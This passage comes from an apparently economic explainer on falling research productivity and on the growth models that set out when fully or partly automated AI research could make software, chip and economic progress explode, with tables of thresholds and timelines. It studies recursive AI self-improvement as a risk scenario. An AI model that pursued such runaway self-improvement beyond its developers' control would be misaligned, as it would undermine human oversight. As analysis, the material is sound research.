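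| Firms' sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The last column relies on λ being 1. This assumption affects r less than β, because on a balanced growth path r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, whatever λ is. If λ were 0.5, the economy's β would be about 1.55, but r would still be about 0.32.

The estimates of β for chips and for the whole economy differ fifteenfold, but both are above zero, which implies diminishing returns. Keeping up the same percentage growth takes 15% more researchers after chip density doubles, and 8.6 times as many after TFP doubles. If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth in chip density would halve after density had risen 32-fold, while TFP growth would halve after TFP had risen by 25%.

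In calendar time, however, chip progress would slow sooner because density is growing so fast. Starting from present growth rates, density would double five times, and its growth rate would halve, in about 14 years, while TFP growth would take a little over 20 years to halve. The rapid growth in density is also why research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though β is much lower. The industry uses up its ideas quickly because its research effort has grown so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this growth in effort reflects demand for better chips in almost every line of business.

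### Why ideas might get harder to find

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Samuel Kortum's 1997 model formalizes this by treating research as a random search. Each unit of research draws a new technique at random, and the draw is useful only if it beats the best technique so far. Suppose the chance of drawing a technique better than x is x^(−k). If the best technique has quality A, one draw in A^k beats it, and the average success improves on it by the same percentage whatever A is. Growth per draw is then proportional to A^(−k), which is the idea production function with β = k. If k is 3.1, doubling A makes successes 8.6 times rarer.

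Kortum's model also explains why the number of patents stayed fairly level for much of the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew. Researchers made more draws, but each draw was less likely to beat the best existing technique. The model's predictions depend on how common very good techniques are. If the chance that a draw beats x falls as e^(−x), the best of N draws rises with the logarithm of N, so even exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress.

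Benjamin Jones proposed a different explanation in 2009, the burden of knowledge. The more people have discovered, the longer a newcomer has to study before contributing anything new. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. On this account, it takes more years and more people to acquire the knowledge needed for the next idea, though the idea itself may be no harder to find for someone who already knows enough.

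Past discoveries can also make new ones easier. Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Thomas Edison, for example, arrived at domestic electric lighting by combining the light bulb with the idea of a gas distribution network. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 100 ideas can form 4,950. If a fixed fraction of pairs worked and researchers could try every pair at once, the stock of ideas would grow faster and faster. In Weitzman's model, the cost of turning possible combinations into usable ideas eventually limits growth.

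That is compatible with falling research productivity, because a surplus of untested combinations doesn't help a researcher who can't tell which ones are worth testing. AI might help with the choice. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds AI to a model in which firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. In the model, distant combinations fail more often but bring larger gains when they succeed. AI performs a fraction of the research tasks and makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

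But AI also helps a firm's rivals. If competitors innovate more often, a successful firm has less time to profit before one of them displaces it, so risky projects become less attractive. Under some conditions, automating more research tasks first pushes firms towards more radical ideas and, past a threshold, back towards incremental ones. Total knowledge may still grow faster because smaller advances arrive more often, or its growth may speed up and then slow down. Bazzichi and colleagues derive these possibilities mathematically and illustrate them with a simulation, so they do not establish which is more likely in practice.

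### Is the decline real?

Critics have questioned both sides of the ratio. The wage series may overstate the growth of research effort. As more people attend college, the average graduate may be less able, so average earnings understate how much the pay of an equally able graduate has risen. In the online appendix, Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowers the economy's β to 2.5. Dividing by GDP per person instead of wages gives 2.6. The estimate for chips stays at 0.2 either way. Americans also use the ideas of foreign researchers, but the number of researchers in the OECD has risen 3.4-fold since 1981, and including them makes the decline in research productivity similar or larger.

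Official figures may also have missed much of the informal research of the 1930s. But even if effort grew only tenfold instead of 23-fold, β would still be about 2.4.

For the chip estimate, Bloom and colleagues had to decide how much of each company's R&D to count. They used data on more than 35 companies and, for conglomerates, counted a share of R&D equal to the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. The blog Nintil points out that including Intel greatly increases the measured decline, and raises the possibility that Intel simply got worse at research. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is near the middle of the alternatives they tried, but it still depends partly on a few large firms.

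A stronger objection, made by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, is that a substantial part of the decline comes from the expansion of the research workforce. If the people best suited to research tend to choose it, a growing research sector has to recruit less able researchers, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu infer from the spread of earnings in different occupations that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially.

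Ekerdt and Wu's July 2026 appendix adds more direct evidence. Scientists and engineers from a group of young Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than their counterparts in the 1979 survey. Other workers' scores did not shift in this way. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations per year of patents than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the patent result could reflect less experience rather than less ability, and that the burden of knowledge might explain some of it.

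If ability had fallen by 1% a year, correcting for it would lower β to 2.5, about as much as using the higher wage series does. Once the share of people who work in research levels off, as it eventually must, average ability stops falling for this reason. For given values of λ and β, Ekerdt and Wu's model then has the same long-run growth rate as a model in which everyone is equally able. But attributing the whole historical decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find would overestimate β.

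Another group of economists, including Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt, argued in the late 1990s that the totals are misleading because a larger economy makes more products. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has a constant research staff and may improve at a constant rate. This objection does not apply to the case studies of chips and crops, where research productivity fell within a single line of research. If growth comes mostly from inventing new products, the relevant measure is research productivity across the whole economy, which has fallen too. Bloom and colleagues concede one loophole, which is that all the extra researchers might be improving existing products while a constant number invent new ones as successfully as before. They consider this unlikely because no existing growth model explains why a growing economy would divide its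 researchers this way.

### Are ideas getting scarcer, or less valuable?

Bloom and colleagues count an idea as whatever raises technology by a given percentage. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Measuring progress in percentages makes the decline in research productivity look steeper, but productivity measured with TFP has also fallen in absolute terms. Since the economy's β is well above 1, the absolute gain per researcher has dropped by roughly a factor of 13 since the 1930s.

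By contrast, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that US firms get more patents from a given amount of R&D than they used to. Firms whose patenting grows faster also raise their labour productivity faster, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper, likewise finds that the effect of R&D on manufacturers' productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It attributes the stagnation of overall growth to rivalry, with new technologies making older ones obsolete sooner.

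Patents are a poor unit of progress because a trivial patent counts as much as a revolutionary one. The Census Bureau paper is harder to dismiss because it measures output by productivity itself. It suggests that private returns to research can rise while the economy gains little, if part of each firm's gain comes at the expense of its rivals. In a growth model where A is TFP, β is high whether the cause is this rivalry or ideas getting harder to find, because only the amount of research needed to raise A matters in the model. The cause still matters for forecasts, because if rivalry is responsible, machines that produced inventions much faster would also make existing ones obsolete much faster.

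The choice of measure matters just as much when comparing sectors. With an r of 5, doubling cumulative research on chips makes them 32 times as dense, but not 32 times as valuable. When Bloom and colleagues measured the chip industry's TFP instead of density, using the two alternative wage series, they estimated a β of 0.3 and an r of about 3. For US farming as a whole, the same approach gave a β of 1.5 or 1.6, far below the estimates for most individual crops.

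### From human researchers to machines

None of these estimates was made with machine researchers in mind, and how much of the decline would carry over to them depends on its causes. If good techniques are rare, as in Kortum's model, they would be rare for machines too. But a company that runs a million copies of an AI system does not have to recruit less able copies as it expands, so the effect that Ekerdt and Wu describe would disappear. The burden of knowledge would also be lighter, because a new copy of a trained system starts with everything the original learned, while a human researcher has to spend years learning what others already know. For both reasons, an r of 0.32 may be too low for machines.

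However, Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort includes all research spending, so it grows when laboratories buy more equipment as well as when they hire more people. Their r therefore describes what happens when all research inputs grow together. Doubling only the thinking, with the same laboratories and experiments, would probably achieve less.

Applying the estimate to an explosion also means extrapolating far beyond the evidence. TFP has roughly tripled since the 1930s, which doesn't establish that β would stay the same over another ten doublings. Chip density has doubled some twenty times since the early 1970s, so the chip estimate is a better guide to long runs of progress, but only for one technology. Direct estimates for AI software are more relevant to the feedback loop in AI research. For the wider economy, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*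 (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which feedback between sectors is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

### Crowding after a breakthrough

All these models treat the difficulty of finding ideas as a property of the ideas, and the only feature of the research community they include is its size. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that how researchers divide their attention also matters. If ten thousand people all work on the winning approach, they neglect alternatives that might lead to the next breakthrough.

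Lu and colleagues examined 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They counted a noun in a title or abstract as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years. An idea was new when it first met this test and dead after failing it three years in a row. They tracked the stock of living ideas through three periods, separated by AlexNet (the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep-learning boom) and the Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models).

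Each breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas and raised the ceiling towards which the stock of ideas was growing. Near the end of each period, the stock fell below its projected ceiling. Lu and colleagues call the shortfall modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer, but give no figure for either. The stock has begun to bend downwards since the arrival of large language models, but they consider that period too short for a firm conclusion.

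Lu and colleagues give figures for the narrowing of attention. The Gini coefficient of paper keywords, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was flat for decades and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. Of about 919,000 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% were into AI. That share is less striking given that Lu and colleagues divide computer science into only three subfields, and that AI accounted for 40% to 55% of all papers after 2017.

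The evidence for exhaustion is thin. Lu and colleagues fit a separate curve to each period, with six adjustable parameters. The AlexNet period lasted only from 2012 to 2017, so it has about as many annual observations as the curve has parameters, and the curve could fit almost any path. The curve also has a final decline built into it, so fitting it cannot test whether a decline had to occur. The results hold when noun phrases replace single nouns, but the method can still miss a new idea when an old word takes on a new meaning.

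Structural biology provides a partial check. New ideas in the field rose and then fell after cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen proteins, and again after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The second peak was much weaker, which Lu and colleagues attribute to AlphaFold at first influencing only computational researchers. AlphaFold also revived old ideas that had almost died out, so a breakthrough can reopen lines of research as well as exhaust them.

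The study doesn't measure how well AI systems perform, so it gives no estimate of β. A field can use fewer distinct words while its technology improves rapidly. The study's argument about crowding is more relevant to λ, because researchers who all follow the same approach are more likely to repeat each other's work. Copies of a single AI model could do this more than people do, because they are trained on the same data and likely to pursue the same projects.

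## When automated research makes growth explode

Once machines do all the research, research effort depends on technology itself. The idea production function then becomes dA/dt = kA^p, and progress accelerates only if p is above one.

### Why the returns to research must exceed one

Suppose that AI systems do every part of AI research and run on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of research work that each unit of computing power can do. If C is the computing power, the number of effective researchers is

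R = C × A

where one effective researcher does as much work as one skilled person. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate this number for a single company. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. Dividing one by the other gives 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones. If better software then halved the computing power needed for the same work, the same chips could run 40 million.

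Putting C × A in place of R in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (C A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since the hardware is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and p is 1+λ−β. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δC^λ A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. If β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1. Because the equation is a power law, any r above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity.

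More computing power would raise the growth rate immediately, but C does not appear in the exponent. A company with twice the computing power therefore progresses faster, but it has the same r, so its progress is no more likely to accelerate.

The condition is easiest to understand when λ = 1. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, but it also uses up ideas, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. At r = 1.2, β is 0.83 and the work rises 1.78-fold, so twice as many researchers finish the next doubling in 89% of the time the last one took. At r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and the work rises 2.38-fold, so the next doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

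These small differences add up. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| r | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 years | 25 years | 164 years | Never end |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | Never end |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6.3 years | 8.3 years | 9.2 years |

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of 0.32 for the whole US economy. If AI software had the same r, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before, and the fourth would take about 79 years.

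Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ−β. If r is 1.2 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the whole series takes almost 18 times as long as the first doubling, instead of nine times.

Chan and colleagues work through a faster case. They average estimates from three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Because λ−β is 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software is about 360 times as efficient and its growth rate has risen tenfold, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

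The same equation reaches infinity only two months later. Since the time remaining is inversely proportional to the growth rate, a tenfold rise in that rate always comes 90% of the way to the singularity. The 17-month figure also depends on the unusually high λ, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold rise would take 23 months, and with a λ of 0.5 it would take 44. The uncertainty about r matters even more, since plausible values extend below one for two of the three subfields.

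### The condition missing from Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than any of these growth models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine.

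But even if each machine can design a better one, whether growth explodes depends on how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to design. At r = 0.8, every generation of software produces a better successor and improvement never stops, yet progress keeps slowing down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and adds that growth may also fail to explode because some input other than AI slows the loop.

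The philosopher David Chalmers found the gap by setting out Good's argument in formal steps. In *The Singularity* (2010), he calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It would fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to about 21%, so intelligence would never rise beyond that. This is a more complete failure than when r is below one, since in that case A still grows without a ceiling.

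Even if the proportionality thesis is true, progress need not accelerate. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes a year to build, intelligence grows by a steady 10% a year. Chalmers supports the claim that the later steps would be quick by separately assuming that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The growth equation needs no separate assumption about timing, because λ and β together determine how long each improvement takes.

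### Letting capital accumulate

So far the amount of hardware has been fixed, but an economy can also use its output to build more machines. Aghion and colleagues give four examples of how this reinvestment, or self-improving AI, could make growth explode. Some of their symbols clash with the ones used here, so below, f_G is the automated share of tasks in making goods, f_R is the automated share in research, and η is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1% and other inputs stay the same.

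The first example is the Type I economy described earlier, in which machines do all the work of making goods. It requires f_G to equal one and technology to keep improving for reasons outside the model. If technology stopped improving, growth would settle at a constant rate.

In the second example, machines do all the research while people still make the goods, so that

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

and output is A times the number of workers. People invest part of the output in new capital, which then does more research. Growth explodes if β is below one. This is the same condition as r > 1, because λ is 1 in this equation. Capital takes the place of C × A. Its owners can build more of it as better technology raises output, so the research workforce grows even though no machine has become better at research.

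To prove this, we ignore depreciation and choose units in which saving adds exactly A to the capital stock K each year. Capital then grows at the rate A/K, and technology, A, grows at the rate K/A^β. The product of these rates is A^(1−β). Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so its growth rate must exceed the product's square root, A^((1−β)/2). If β is below one, the growth rate therefore rises at least as fast as a positive power of A, which is enough for a singularity.

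The third example doesn't require full automation of anything. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly one. Then

Y = A^η K^(f_G) L^(1−f_G)

dA/dt = K^(f_R) S^λ A^(1−β)

where S is a fixed number of human researchers. Growth explodes if

[η / (1−f_G)] × [f_R / β] > 1

The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1%. Multiplying it by f_R gives the resulting boost to research. Growth explodes if this boost exceeds β, the drag from ideas getting harder to find. When half the tasks in each sector are automated and β is 0.5, η has to be above 0.5 for growth to explode.

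With η = 1 and the same automated share in both sectors, the threshold is one third if β is 0.5, and 76% if β is 3.1, the estimate for the US economy. Even with the 76% threshold, growth could explode while people still did almost a quarter of the tasks and nothing could be produced without them. This result assumes σ = 1. If σ is any lower, a fixed set of tasks that only people can do rules out the explosion.

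(The last step of the proof that Aghion and colleagues published for this example is wrong. The economist Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro has since produced another, so the result stands.)

The fourth example starts with intelligence. An AI system improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks according to

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(1+ω)

which explodes if ω is above zero. In the software model above, ω is λ−β, so this is the condition r > 1 once more. The new question is whether the rest of the economy would follow. If physical tasks were not essential, output would explode too, but Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that they are essential. The other possibility is that the AI speeds up research on physical tasks:

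dA_phys/dt = A_cog^ψ F(K, L)

where F stands for the contribution of capital and labour. Aghion and colleagues conclude that productivity at physical tasks explodes whenever ψ is above zero. That is too strong, because intelligence might explode so quickly that little time is left for it to affect anything else. With capital and labour fixed, integrating the equation shows that A_phys becomes infinite at the singularity only if ψ is at least as large as ω. For example, let ω be 1, ψ be 0.5, F be 1, and A_cog start at 1. Intelligence becomes infinite after one year, but in that year A_phys rises by just 2. If intelligence instead levelled off at some enormous but finite level, physical innovation would continue at a very high rate afterwards.

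### The economists' own objections

Aghion and colleagues doubt that any of these explosions would happen in practice, because AI might never be able to do some essential tasks and, even if it could, good ideas might be too rare. AI might ease the burden of knowledge, but it wouldn't change which ideas are there to be found. The economy-wide β of 3.1 is far above the limit of one in the second example, although the 0.2 for chip density is well below it.

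Another obstacle is that some essential inputs may be hard to improve, however intelligent the researcher. For instance, the laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power plants. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate, so explosive progress in one technology need not make output explode. The outcome could be different if machines could also do the remaining tasks.

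The last objection is that automation could weaken the incentive to do human research. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which every innovation has two steps: machines can do the first, but only people can do the second. As AI speeds up the first step, firms have less time to profit from each innovation, as in Bazzichi and colleagues' model. In the limit, where innovations follow each other without a pause, the private return to human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. This mechanism requires a step that machines cannot do, so the objection does not apply when research is fully automated.

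### The recursive reproduction number

A reproduction number in epidemiology is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect, and an outbreak grows if it is above one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

R_AI = χ a / h

Here, a is the percentage by which research speeds up when capability rises by a small unit, and χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. The variable h is the percentage by which research slows because the same unit of progress makes further progress harder. (Burtsev writes σ for h.) If R_AI is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. If it is below one, the effect dies away.

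To compare R_AI with r, measure capability by the logarithm of A and assume that every gain gets through, so that χ is 1. The growth rate of A in the software model is proportional to A^λ/A^β, so a is λ and h is β. R_AI is then λ/β, which is r. The threshold is therefore not a new result, and Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived one closely related to it. In their version, the condition for acceleration is that three factors multiply to more than one:

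- r, the returns to research;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%.

The simple derivation takes the last two to multiply to exactly one.

Burtsev's model adds a delay before an improvement begins to help research. The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits how fast improvements can build on each other. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, a small lead in capability can grow by at most 20% every half-year, or 44% a year, no matter how much research gets done in the meantime. A fixed delay, like Ord's minimum generation time, prevents a singularity but still allows growth to accelerate.

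The model also allows for several developers who learn from each other. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress accelerates across the pair, although neither could sustain that acceleration alone. An estimate of r from one company's internal data would not include this effect of learning from other developers.

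Finally, h can change over time. If capability has a ceiling, h rises without limit as capability approaches it, and R_AI falls to zero. Burtsev simulates this case and records when AI reaches two arbitrary capability thresholds. If AI does not contribute to its own development, it reaches them in years 24 and 96. With weak feedback, R_AI never exceeds one, so growth does not explode, but AI still reaches the thresholds in years 21 and 74, the second about two decades sooner. With the strongest feedback tested, it reaches both between years 4 and 5, after which progress slows again. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

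### Which premises can fail

The claim that fully automated AI research would make progress explode rests on these premises:

- *AI systems can do every research task.* If people still have to do some essential part of the work, R no longer equals C × A, and the scarce human effort may set the pace.
- *Effective research grows in proportion to software efficiency.* This is plausible when better software lets a company run more copies of the same system. It is much less certain when the gain is a more capable system, and Chan and colleagues call their own assumption here questionable. With their λ and β, r is about 1.39. If a 1% improvement in software raised effective research by only 0.7%, the product would be 0.97 and progress would slow.
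- *Research needs nothing else that has to grow.* On fixed hardware, the number of researchers can double while the computing power for their experiments stays the same. Shortages of data could have a similar effect.
- *Improvements reach the next round of research quickly.* Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a delay that never shrinks would rule out a literal singularity.
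- *The returns to research start above one and stay there.* Estimates from past growth may not hold at the speed of an explosion. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) argues that r must eventually fall below one as physical limits approach, so any acceleration is only the first part of an S-shaped curve. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" even before that, because AI will probably improve some parts of the software much more than others. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can only double.
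- *Developers keep using AI to improve AI.* Chalmers's argument allows for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, any of which could stop the process even if r were well above one.

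## Feedback between software, chips and the wider economy

A software intelligence explosion has to run on the chips that already exist, and it fades out if r for software is below one. But AI could also help design better chips, and an economy that produces more with AI could afford more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Davidson and colleagues work out when these loops together make growth explode. They find that this might happen even if AI does only a modest share of the work, provided some of that work is chip research.

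### Two sectors that help each other

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the amount of computing that a dollar buys. A fixed staff of researchers works on each. Better chips let the software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps the chip designers. Leaving out constants, the growth rates are

g_S = H^u / S^(β_S)

g_H = S^v / H^(β_H)

where u and v measure how much each technology helps research on the other. Suppose that β_S is 1, β_H is 0.2, and u and v are both 0.5. Since both β's are positive, neither technology could keep up its growth rate without help.

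Software and chips together can produce accelerating growth. Software growth speeds up if chips improve more than twice as fast as software, because H^0.5 then rises faster than S. Chip growth speeds up if chips improve less than 2.5 times as fast as software, because S^0.5 then rises faster than H^0.2. Both therefore speed up when chips improve between 2 and 2.5 times as fast as software. From any starting point, the ratio moves towards about 2.14, which is inside this range, so growth explodes.

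If u and v were 0.4, chips would have to improve more than 2.5 times as fast as software for software growth to speed up, but less than twice as fast for chip growth to do so. No ratio satisfies both, and progress slows down. The general condition is

u × v > β_S × β_H

The product of the spillovers is 0.25 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, while the product of the difficulty terms is 0.2 in both. Because the spillovers multiply, a strong one can make up for a weak one, but if either spillover is zero, there is no feedback loop.

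With more than two sectors, there are too many routes to check one by one, so Davidson and colleagues collect all the effects in a feedback matrix, a table with one row and one column for each sector. Cunningham and colleagues explain each entry as the percentage by which yearly progress in one sector rises when the level of that sector or another rises by 1%. With a single sector, the only entry is the exponent p from the basic growth equation, and growth explodes if p is above one.

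For a larger table, the largest eigenvalue is the number to compare with one. A particular mix of improvements raises yearly progress in every sector by the same multiple of that sector's improvement, and this multiple is the eigenvalue. In the example, a 1% improvement in software combined with a 2.08% improvement in chips raises yearly progress by 1.04% in software and 2.16% in chips, so the eigenvalue is 1.04. Growth rates climb because yearly progress rises by a slightly larger percentage than the technologies do.

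### Ideas that help research and output that pays for machines

Davidson and colleagues distinguish technological feedback from economic feedback. In technological feedback, ideas from one line of research make other research more productive. For example, better software lets each chip run more AI researchers, some of whom work on chip design. In economic feedback, AI raises output, people invest part of that output in more computers, and the computers run more AI.

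If machines can make everything, including more machines, economic feedback doesn't require new ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

The loop can also run through a single company. A developer with a better model earns more revenue and buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. They say revenue at AI companies is growing about threefold a year, but that outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending. For now, this loop therefore depends more on investors' expectations of AI than on revenue from customers.

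The feedback loop through the whole economy has been much weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The two kinds of feedback may also need different abilities. An AI system that excels at optimising algorithms can speed up software research without being much use to a hospital or a building firm, so software progress could accelerate without economic output doing the same.

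### The condition for an explosion

Davidson and colleagues apply the test to an economy with four activities: making goods and services, software research, chip research, and research for the rest of the economy. AI performs a fraction of the tasks in each. Growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

The f's are the automated shares, in the order just given. The r's are the returns to research on software, chips and everything else. Research on everything else raises the economy's TFP. α is capital's share of income, and 1−α is labour's.

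To see where the terms come from, suppose that AI labour, the total amount of work that AI systems can do, rises by 1%. AI labour is the efficiency of software times the computing power that a dollar buys times the number of dollars spent on chips, so anything that raises one of these raises AI labour in the same proportion. The increase comes back in four ways:

- Output rises by (1−α)f_Y% at first. As people invest part of the gain in buildings and ordinary machines, the rise grows to f_Y%, and spending on chips rises with it.
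- Software research effort rises by f_S%, so software eventually improves by f_S r_S%.
- Chip research effort rises by f_H%, so a dollar eventually buys f_H r_H% more computing.
- Other research effort rises by f_A%, which raises TFP by f_A r_A%. Investment again enlarges the effect on output, to f_A r_A/(1−α)%, and more output pays for more chips.

If these four terms add up to more than 1%, the original increase has produced a larger one, and growth accelerates. The first and last terms are economic feedback, and the middle two are technological.

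Davidson and colleagues set r_S to 1, r_H to 5, r_A to 0.32 and labour's share to 0.6. The chip and TFP values are those of Bloom and colleagues. The condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1

| Activity | Weight in the sum | Automation needed if AI works only there |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | about 100% |
| Software research | 1 | about 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
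| Other research | 0.53 | Not enough even at 100% |

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to 7.53 and the threshold is 1/7.53, or 13%. If it works only on software and chips, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%.

Chip research supplies two thirds of the total when automation is equal everywhere. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in goods production. The formula gives a ratio of five for that comparison. The ratio is nearly ten when chip research is compared with research in the rest of the economy.

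If production is fully automated (f_Y = 1) but research is not automated at all, the sum is exactly one, so growth is fast but exponential. Automating any research would then make growth explosive. Automating research for the rest of the economy has far less effect, because with an r of 0.32, even full automation gets only about halfway to the threshold.

The 13% threshold is easy to misread because the model weights tasks by how much people spend on them. Automating 13% of the items on a list of office chores might count for little. If AI did 13% of the work in making goods and services, and labour's share of income had been 60%, about 8% of the income from that production would go to the owners of AI systems. The 13% must also hold in chip factories' research departments and in drug laboratories, not just in the industries where AI is easiest to use.

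### Growth below the threshold, and dates above it

Automation can speed up growth considerably without making it explosive. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate of output, and that automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive. The additional five points have such a large effect because feedback compounds. If each gain produces a further gain half its size, an initial gain of 1 grows to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each further gain is nine tenths the size of the last, the total is 10, and if it is the same size, the total grows without limit.

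Just above the threshold an explosion can still be far off. Output might take many decades to become infinite in the model. To get dates, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy fitted to recent trends in AI progress:

| Share of tasks that AI performs | Sum in the condition | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 years |
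| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

(The text of the paper swaps the first two dates. The note to its figure has them this way round, and more automation should bring the explosion closer, not delay it.)

Growth explodes soonest in the third case, although its sum is lower than the second's. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start, and software improves quickly. The third case is also the most relevant for the next few years, since AI companies are trying to automate their own research first.

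### How much depends on the chosen numbers?

Changing one assumption at a time in the formula shows which results are fragile.

| Assumption | Threshold with equal automation everywhere | Sum with all of software and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13% | 1.33 |
| r_S = 0.5 | 14% | 0.83 |
| r_H = 3 | 18% | 1.23 |
| r_H = 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
| No new or better chips | 100% | 1.00 |

The 13% threshold depends on the assumption that chip research will remain as productive as it has been for half a century, and barely on software. The six-year result holds even with much worse returns in chip research, but it depends on software, because the sum drops below one if r_S is under about 0.67.

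That is a problem because the evidence for r_S comes from chess engines. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied Stockfish, an unusually well-documented chess program. They converted each gain in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have produced it, so about 99 points on the Elo scale count as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests the program's developers ran each day. One jump in the data in 2020 came from a single innovation, a small neural network for evaluating positions.

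A chess program is a poor stand-in for a language model, since it does one thing and its success is easy to measure. The estimate also measures research effort in tests, which are experiments that use computing power. It therefore describes the effect of running more experiments, whereas automated researchers would mainly add more thinking.

Others have drawn different values of r from the same study. Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, quotes 0.8 for computer chess and between 1.1 and 3.5 for two other kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25. With that value, automating 80% of software research would be enough for an explosion without help from chips or the wider economy, whereas with an r of 0.8 even full automation would not be enough.

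The value of 5 for chips is based on a longer record, but it too describes all research inputs growing together. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research and that the rest is physical. Automating all the thinking would then contribute 0.6 × 5, or 3, still far above one. On the same assumption, AI would have to do a third of the thinking to reach the 20% threshold for chip research alone.

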